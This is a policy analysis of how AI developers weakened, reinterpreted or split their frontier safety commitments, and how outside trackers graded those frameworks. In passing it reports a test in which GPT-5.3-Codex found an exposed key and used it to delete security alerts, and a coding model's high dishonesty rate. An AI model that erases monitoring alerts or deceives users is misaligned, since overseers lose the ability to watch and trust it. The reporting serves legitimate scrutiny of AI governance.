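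Thomas also said that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published it. In the meantime, the company issued version 2.2, which still contained the promise. The early discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided on the change, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the new version only shortly before its release. But people who joined or trusted the company during 2025 because of the promise might reasonably have wanted to know that it was under review.

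In Anthropic's defence, it had always said that it could revise the policy, and it did so openly, before any known case in which the old text would have required a pause. Under the definitions used here, the revision was therefore a loosening, not a breach. Hubinger maintained after the change that he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would stay fixed. Thomas added that no version of the policy had explained exactly what a "commitment" meant in a document that Anthropic expected to amend.

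Ó hÉigeartaigh replies to this kind of defence that people need commitments most when conditions are unfavourable. A promise to pause demands nothing of a developer while its safeguards are ready. The promise is valuable only when waiting would set the developer back, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected to face that situation. The withdrawal is also in tension with the similar promise Anthropic signed in Seoul in 2024, although Anthropic can avoid an outright contradiction because it sets its own thresholds.

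Many of the critics do not want Anthropic to follow the old policy. Habryka considers it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but says the company should never have published it and should be held accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting this early is better than changing the rules just before a release. But he worries that if people excuse Anthropic because its reasons were good, it will have no incentive to keep its next promise, since the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is public anger and lost trust. He therefore wants the company to call its plans intentions, not commitments. He has also said that he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period even though doing so significantly harms the company.

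### What outsiders gained and lost

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A release in breach of the old promise would have drawn heavy criticism and perhaps attention from regulators. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Anthropic will not get the same reaction if it publishes a Risk Report in which it calls the danger unacceptable and then defends the release.

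GovAI weighs this against the new information Anthropic has to provide. Anthropic must now explain in a regular report why it goes ahead with its models, including some that it uses only internally, and GovAI says no other frontier company does this in a structured way. The Roadmap also sets goals that outsiders can check Anthropic against, whereas the old policy required ASL-4 safeguards at higher thresholds without ever clearly defining them. Anthropic also did not weaken any safeguard it already had in place.

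Overall, they are cautiously favourable. They think openly dropping the promise was better than Anthropic's other two options, which were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and later use its exception for careless competitors. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The new policy creates much the same temptation, because Anthropic may still rely on comparisons with competitors in a Risk Report, though it must now publish them.

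GovAI also thought from the start that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which makes the loss look smaller. Someone who had put the chance of a pause at one in three would see a much larger loss. GovAI names several promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. Without them, Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

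Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting, but told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds that can halt development, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Risk Reports every few months can record such an increase, but somebody still has to decide when it has gone too far, a decision Anthropic had tried to make in advance under the old policy.

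GovAI's favourable verdict also depends on how other companies respond. GovAI feared that they would use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute argued in July 2026 that something like this had happened, and one said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their competitor provisions in 2025, so Anthropic's decision of February 2026 can't have prompted them, but Anthropic had added its own exception in October 2024, before either company.

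### Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI

According to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause. One reviewer concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own.

Google DeepMind added provisions about competitors in February and September 2025. Both give it a reason to go ahead in cases where absolute risk alone would have been a reason to wait, which supports the claim that it weakened its commitment.

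But "voided" implies that Google DeepMind no longer has to hold a model back under any circumstances, and neither provision goes that far. If Wren belonged to Google DeepMind and was far more dangerous than any competitor's model, the company could not justify releasing it by comparing it with competitors' models. The institute's complaint about authority may matter more in practice. It says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives, and a pause commitment does little if only the people who want the release can enforce it.

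The claim about Meta has less support. Meta's "uniquely enable" test seriously weakens any duty to stop, but the test has been there since Meta's first framework, so it isn't a retreat. Any retreat must have come in the 2026 framework. In its summary, the institute quotes no passage where Meta permits something it previously ruled out, and it praises Meta for describing threats in more detail and for adding provisions on loss of control. The reviewer may be right, but the claim rests on one expert's judgement without a comparison of the wording.

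OpenAI still has a pause commitment at its highest level, Critical. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This commitment applies whether or not OpenAI can show that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful. In a close race, OpenAI's written commitment is therefore stricter than the one in Anthropic's appendix.

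The promise still has weak points. OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself, so it can end a halt by setting the requirements and then concluding that it has met them. Its leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, a power the institute wants it to give up. The competitor clause also applies at the Critical level.

By the summer of 2026 the leading companies were discussing a coordinated pause instead. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first, and none of the proposals defined what would start or end a pause or who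 would decide.

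## Commitments narrowed by interpretation or by a second document

When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, it published a new version of its policy that anyone could compare with the old one. But a developer can also narrow a commitment without changing its text. It can interpret the commitment narrowly when it wants to release a model, or it can write a separate document to satisfy the law that omits its stronger promises.

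The main examples of companies reading their commitments narrowly come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the watchdog's complaints against OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three companies have responded, and some of the complaints are stronger than others.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and safeguards against the model itself

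OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, this was the first launch that the company treated as having High capability for cyberattacks, and it did so as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the levels set for all three cyber tests.

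If a model is rated High for cyberattacks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment" because a model that is good at hacking might break out of the company's internal controls.

OpenAI's system for monitoring its employees' use of the model reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it justifies its safeguards. It said it didn't need such a report because the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

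The framework gives this reading some support. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI describes the danger from a hacking model as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The phrase appears in the column that explains the risk, and the column of required safeguards has no such condition. Still, one could argue that a safeguard is unnecessary when the risk it addresses cannot arise.

Two other passages in the framework count against OpenAI's reading. The framework lists long-range autonomy as a Research Category, with a potential response of requiring a misalignment report for any autonomous model that is High in a tracked category. If the cyber rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that response. An appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI was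 supposed to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report rather than cite it as a reason to skip the report.

The two readings differ on what OpenAI must do when it is unsure whether the model can act autonomously. The plain reading requires OpenAI to show that the model cannot or to protect against the possibility, while OpenAI's reading imposes no duty until it concludes that the model can. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, so it would probably have struggled to show that the model could not act autonomously. It went ahead despite this uncertainty, even though it treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason for caution.

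The evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off security alerts, found a key that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed that the model was still making progress on cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular. Hacking on instruction is also different from carrying out a hidden plan, and OpenAI said its monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

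An OpenAI spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Before the dispute, the forum essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

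The text fits the critics' reading better than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's is possible. If the critics are right, OpenAI breached its framework in February and will loosen it by writing its own reading into the next version. Even if OpenAI is right, it waited until the release to explain a rule that outsiders had understood differently. No independent body settles such disputes before a release. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

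### Deep Think and the duty to test again

On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model uses more computing power on hard problems. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires the company to reassess a model if a new version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap may come from the mode's extra computing power, since Gemini 3 Pro is the ordinary model. But Google's *The latest AI news we announced in February* describes the release as "a major upgrade", so the company would struggle to argue that the improvement was immaterial.

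When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher infers that people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

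Google DeepMind's later safety report, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), makes the upgrade look less alarming. A full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode found that the model had not reached any of the company's capability thresholds. In four of the five risk areas, it also stayed below the lower "alert threshold", which gives early warning. It passed the alert threshold in cyber, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but Deep Think mode did not make it more capable of attacks. However, its average score on AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, and it almost always solved three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently.

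The report gives its month of publication but not the dates of the tests, so it is unclear when Google did this work. If Google finished its assessment before 12 February, it met the duty quoted above, which requires it to assess a model but not to publish the results. If it relied on the tests of Gemini 3 Pro until Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, it probably broke its rule, even though the later results were reassuring.

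Like Anthropic in 2023, Google DeepMind uses a safety buffer, which it could have cited to justify some reliance on older tests as long as a model stayed below the alert thresholds. That defence would not have covered cyber, where Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind also says it tests again whenever it detects a significant jump in capability.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. According to the essay *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it introduces "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a new model version has improved enough to matter. This formal step should make it harder to overlook an upgrade like Deep Think, but outsiders would still need to know the assessment's result and date to check whether Google had followed the rule.

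### Grok Code Fast 1 and the limit on dishonesty

xAI's case involves a simpler rule. In August 2025 the company published a framework that set a limit on how often its models could lie on MASK, a public test of honesty. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the condition for deploying a system as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2".

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

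The quoted rule contains no exception for coding models. xAI's own *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also weakens the company's answer. In it, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, so it ran most of the safety tests it had run on Grok 4, its general-purpose model. The same reason seems to apply to the limit on one of the test results.

xAI had a better defence available. It reported that Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 at potentially dangerous tasks, and concluded that the overall risk of misuse or loss of control was low. A dishonest model that can't do much may well be safer than an honest one that can. But xAI had set a limit on dishonesty alone, whatever else the model could do. Gallagher also argues that loss of control is a greater concern when a model acts as an agent, as coding models do.

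This is the strongest of the three complaints because the reported result was almost 22 percentage points over a numerical limit, though it may concern the least useful rule. According to the forum post, MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so xAI could have kept to its limit without making its models much safer.

Later results were close to the limit. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a product page for another xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. The sentence quoted from the framework doesn't specify which setting counts, so even a numerical limit can be interpreted in the developer's favor.

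xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before California's SB 53 took effect, so the company could not have violated it. The day before the law took effect, xAI published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which includes a tendency to deceive users among the behaviours xAI evaluates.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's second documents

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to comply with SB 53, which makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish. Using their existing voluntary frameworks for compliance might have turned those frameworks into legal obligations.

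Anthropic supported SB 53 and, shortly before the law took effect, published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, a critic, describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In January 2026 the RSP still contained the pause commitment. If Anthropic had failed to pause when the RSP required it, the company would have broken its word but, on Gallagher's account, not the law. Anthropic removed the commitment from the RSP in February, which narrowed the gap between the two documents.

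OpenAI's equivalent is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. OpenAI designates it as the framework California requires and as the public summary of the framework the company needs under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The compliance document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. For cyberattacks, its two upper tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word.

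The compliance document requires less of OpenAI when a model reaches one of those levels. Its top tier does not trigger the halt in development that the Preparedness Framework requires at Critical. It also has no counterpart to the rule at issue with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight.

| Promise | Document | Enforceable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
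| OpenAI halts development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards | Preparedness Framework | Probably not |
| OpenAI has safeguards against misalignment when it uses a High cyber model widely inside the company | Preparedness Framework | Probably not since May 2026 |
| OpenAI withholds a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
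| OpenAI assesses the risk of loss of control | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes |
| Anthropic delays a highly capable model while it has a clear lead | RSP | No, on Gallagher's account |
| Anthropic assesses models against its legal risk tiers | Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes, but with no binding safeguards attached |

The answers for OpenAI are uncertain because it also writes that the Preparedness Framework and the compliance document "together describe" its practices. A court might conclude that this makes parts of the framework binding. In February, before the compliance document existed, the Midas Project treated the framework as legally binding when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

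A reasonable argument for having two documents is that a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less if breaking any promise in its voluntary framework carried a legal penalty. A separate document lets a developer publish ambitious or experimental commitments without risking that penalty. However, outsiders may mistakenly assume that the law enforces those commitments.

Even the binding document leaves room for interpretation. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 again (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

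In the compliance document, OpenAI promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish details of its assessments when it launches a model. For cyberattacks, it can point to its public rating of Astra as Critical, which is defined almost exactly like the document's top tier. It has no equivalent rating for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that category. To defend the omission, OpenAI might have to argue that a tier was not appropriate or practicable, or that it published enough detail in another form.

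### What the law requires when a framework changes

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. According to Forlini, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU Code of Practice places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Gallagher notes that all three let the companies decide what their frameworks contain and check their own compliance.

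OpenAI's compliance document describes how the company expects to meet the Californian and European rules when it revises a framework. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog of material changes, with its reasons for them, within 30 days of the update. It will review the whole document at least once every 12 months. If a review under the EU Code finds that OpenAI has not met its obligations, the company will draw up and carry out a plan to fix this.

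None of these steps prevents a company from weakening its framework. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024, it published the change and gave a reason. That would have been enough to meet a duty to publish and justify changes, even if every outside expert had found the reason unconvincing.

The 30-day period also lets a developer explain a change too late to affect a release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard for insiders on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Under a 30-day rule like OpenAI's, it could have waited until three weeks after the release to disclose the change.

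A duty to explain changes still has some value because it creates a dated record and may lead a company to keep a stronger rule rather than defend a weaker one in public. But it also gives companies a reason to reinterpret a rule instead of revising it. If OpenAI is only clarifying what its framework always meant, it has no change to justify.

The Californian penalty adds little pressure. When Gallagher wrote in 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion, a rate at which it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt its reputation more than the fine would hurt its finances, but someone first has to investigate and prove the violation.

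### The case for letting developers write the rules

The policy analyst Dean Ball sees SB 53's flexibility as arguably a strength. As Gallagher summarises his view, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should take the lead. Gallagher accepts much of this and adds that lawmakers had to build on existing industry practice to get anything passed.

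Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer, which the company later admitted it could not predict with confidence, supports Ball's argument. If a legislature had written that number into law, every developer might have had to claim a precision nobody had, and correcting the mistake would have required new legislation. Writing xAI's limit on dishonesty into law would have been even worse.

But the argument is about who should write the rules, and the three disputes over releases were about who should interpret them. An independent body could have decided whether OpenAI's cyber rule depended on autonomy, and it would not have needed to write any thresholds to do so. Developers would still write the rules, but they could no longer decide on the day of a release what those rules meant.

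Gallagher wants to go further and stop companies from writing their own standards. His model is American accounting, where a private nonprofit with technical expertise writes the standards that companies must follow, and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. This would answer Ball's worry about slow policymakers, but the bodies do not exist yet, and they would have to recruit from the few people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the developers.

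In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, which would remove even the duty to publish one. In August, by contrast, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

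## How outside trackers judged the changes

The laws let developers write their own frameworks and check their own compliance, so most outside scrutiny comes from nonprofits and individual researchers. Some record changes, some give grades and some only describe the frameworks.

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks is only descriptive. It lists their common parts, such as the timing of tests and the conditions for halting development, and counts how many companies include each one. The Midas Project runs two trackers. Watchtower records edits to the policies AI companies publish, and the Seoul tracker monitors whether companies have kept the commitments they signed in May 2024.

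A record of edits is the best tool for catching changes the developer did not announce. OpenAI's list of revisions omitted the narrowing of its duty to test fine-tuned models, and Anthropic's online summary of version 2.1 did not mention the promise it had dropped. Anyone comparing the old and new texts line by line would have found both changes. But a record of edits does not show which ones matter, because it includes corrected typos as well as deleted promises.

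The other trackers give grades. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, SaferAI scores frameworks, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, which scores companies' safety practices more broadly. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025, five months before Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment.

| Tracker | What it examines | What it publishes |
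|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices in six areas, including frameworks | Letter grades and comments |
| SaferAI's study | The text of 12 frameworks | Percentage scores on 65 criteria |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices in general | Percentage scores |
| METR's comparison | The parts that frameworks have in common | Descriptions and counts |
| Watchtower | Edits to companies' policies | A record of changes |
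| Seoul tracker | Promises made at the 2024 summit | A record of whether companies kept them |

### The Index's verdict and its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff gathered public documents, press reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and not all graded every area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

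The experts assessed safety frameworks on four indicators: how a company identifies risks, how it turns them into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and who makes and checks the decisions.

The report's main finding on frameworks was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Readers can check whether these four companies lost marks, as one might expect, by comparing the Future of Life Institute's two 2025 editions, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

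| Developer | Framework grade, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |

Over the whole year, all four companies that had weakened their pledges improved their grades. Between December and July, Google DeepMind's was the only grade among the four to fall, and it fell by one step. xAI, which is not one of the four, also received a lower grade. Meta's grade rose, as did Anthropic's. Anthropic's B- was the highest framework grade in any of these three editions, though the same report urged the company to reverse its retreat on pausing.

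One reason is that the experts considered many things besides a pause commitment. They judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and credited its definitions, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its outside reviews of risk reports. They praised Meta for strong threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster. A company that improves on several such points can raise its average even if it withdraws its most demanding promise.

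The institute objected to OpenAI's competitor clause of April 2025, but that clause was already in force when the experts gave their July 2025 grades, so it was no reason for OpenAI's grade to fall afterwards. Timing does not explain Anthropic's rise, because Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, between the last two editions.

The grades also did not always follow changes in the frameworks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a new version of its framework between July and December 2025, but both companies' grades rose by one step. xAI replaced its draft framework with a vaguer text in August 2025 and kept its D+. The experts may have seen new evidence or changed their minds, but the panel was also different, since only four of the seven experts who gave the 2026 grades had worked on the July 2025 edition.

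If one of five experts grading an area is replaced by someone who grades a company two full letters higher, the company's average rises by 0.4 points on the institute's scale. That is enough to turn a C+ into a B- even if the company's framework hasn't changed. A one-step movement is therefore weak evidence that a framework has become better or worse. Google DeepMind's three-step rise from D+ to C+ in late 2025 is stronger evidence.

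Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI an overall score of 2.31, a C+, in December 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI scored 2.28, which the report lists as a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its text.

The experts' written comments are more informative about the pause pledges than the grades are, but a comment reported as the panel's view may come from only one expert. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry, according to the Future of Life Institute's detailed findings. The institute's summary attributes this judgement to "reviewers", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributes it to the panel. The other experts may well have agreed, but the report does not show this.

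The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies say about themselves. For example, it does not assess how much they invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Its evidence also ends before Anthropic's version 3.4 and OpenAI's announcement that it was rewriting its framework. The Future of Life Institute had published no newer edition by early December 2026, when its website still listed the summer edition.

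### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used a finer measure, scoring twelve frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. They published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each score. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it, 25% if the framework partly addresses it, and 100% if the framework meets it to the highest standard. A framework scores lower if it says the company "may" do something than if it says the company "will" do it.

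The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which correspond to the Index's four indicators. Google DeepMind scored 22% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 27% for treating them and 11% for governance, for an overall score of 20%. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and the lowest score was 8%, for the Canadian company Cohere.

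These scores are low partly because SaferAI compares AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. The figure is 54% in the study's summary and 51% in its results section. Either way, a company could score nearly three times the median by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

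The study found another loosening by OpenAI. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI set up a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. By the time of the study, none of the twelve companies scored above 10% for looking for unknown risks. OpenAI has since added categories to its compliance document, so it evidently still thinks about what to include, but it no longer promises an ongoing search for new ones.

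SaferAI's study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which still contained the pause commitment, so it can't show whether the framework became worse in 2026. Its scores aren't directly comparable with SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, which also drew on research papers and safety reports on individual models.

### Two revisions before and after

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on the study. This let the researchers compare xAI's draft of February 2025 with its version of August 2025, and Google DeepMind's version 2.0 with version 3.0.

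| Developer | Earlier text | Later text | Where the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside specialists test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside specialists unredacted publications | Outside checks of safeguards and evaluations; outside audit |
| xAI | Notifies law enforcement "immediately" | "may notify" law enforcement | Handling of incidents; sharing information |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring after release draws on misuse incidents, further tests, monitoring statistics and updated threat models | "post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
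| Google DeepMind | The argument for a model's safety "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons thresholds mention scientific protocols and self-replicating agents | "uplift in reference scenarios" | Definition of thresholds and acceptable risk |
| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition | Definition of thresholds and acceptable risk |
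| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | It speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | Definition of thresholds and acceptable risk |
| Google DeepMind | No provision comparing its risk with competitors' | Such a comparison can help justify a release | Definition of acceptable risk |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge to management |

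xAI's changes are the clearer loosenings. Suppose Wren belongs to xAI and somebody uses it to prepare an attack. Under the February text, xAI would have to alert the police at once, while under the August text it could decide not to. Stelling and colleagues found the same shift from "would" to "may" throughout the document. They also point out that xAI now requires outside specialists to be "vetted and qualified", where it used to ask only for "qualified". That change could simply be a sensible precaution before showing someone confidential material.

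xAI could reply that the February text was a draft, so it had not yet adopted these rules. This is fair as far as it goes, but xAI had published the draft and outsiders could reasonably have expected the final version to resemble it. One omission is especially hard to overlook. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, did not contain them.

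Google DeepMind's revision is more mixed. The change to monitoring loosens the framework, because the company no longer has to consider records of attempted misuse or the other evidence it had listed. Merging two cyber thresholds and removing their benchmarks gives it more room to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. But the doubling in the pace of AI research had only ever been an example, so dropping that figure lost less precision than it might seem. Version 2.0 had also joined the three councils with "and/or", which already left unclear which of them would make a decision, so replacing their names with a general phrase made the arrangement only somewhat vaguer.

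The before-and-after comparison also leaves out what Google DeepMind added. Every change listed lowered a score, yet the study elsewhere credits the company as the only one to cover all four risk areas SaferAI suggests. One of these is harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind added in version 3.0, an important tightening of its framework.

Stelling and colleagues name the criteria on which each company lost marks, but do not give the size of each fall. The overall scores probably changed little. The 65 criteria are not weighted equally, but if they were, a fall of 25 points on one of them would lower the overall score by about 0.4 points. xAI lost marks on five criteria, so five such falls would lower its score by about 2 points. The example shows that a company can weaken several promises and hardly move in the ranking.

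One score also shows how weak the competition is. Google DeepMind scored 75% for monitoring its safeguards, the highest of the twelve, even though it lost marks for saying that it "may" update its safety arguments when its monitoring makes this necessary. The study quotes that sentence in explaining the score.

The researchers caution that a company may have learned that a commitment was badly designed, or may have shortened its public document while keeping or improving its internal practice. They say outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart when a company publishes no change log and gives no reasons, especially if it makes the change near an important release. They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, which the company explained publicly at length.

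Learning from experience plausibly explains some of Google DeepMind's changes. A company that has run cyber tests for a year might well find that its two thresholds overlap. Learning less convincingly explains why xAI replaced "immediately" with "may". If xAI had learned that it should notify the police only in certain cases, it could have named those cases.

### Agreement and disagreement

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the other three leading developers, with xAI last of the five. Both found that companies rarely define thresholds in terms an outsider could measure, and that it is often unclear who can stop a release. They also worry that competitor clauses could lower standards across the industry.

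This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the trackers had worked separately. The Future of Life Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI, which also gave the institute the evidence behind its own ratings. SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch for the claim that Grok 4 exceeded xAI's draft thresholds, and the institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in another part of the Index. If SaferAI misread a passage, the institute's experts could easily have repeated the mistake, although they gave their own grades.

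The trackers disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Index also places Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues score only what a framework commits a company to, and they say Meta's has more explicit threat scenarios and firmer language on monitoring. The other two trackers also consider factors such as safety research and published test results, where Google DeepMind does better.

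The trackers also seem to disagree about Google DeepMind's version 3.0. SaferAI took marks off for the changes listed above, while the Index raised the company's framework grade by a full letter in its next edition. The institute later praised Google DeepMind for covering manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models. Both judgements can be right, since version 3.0 covered more dangers but made less precise promises about what the company would do about them. SaferAI's findings are more useful for judging whether the company would ever hold back a model.

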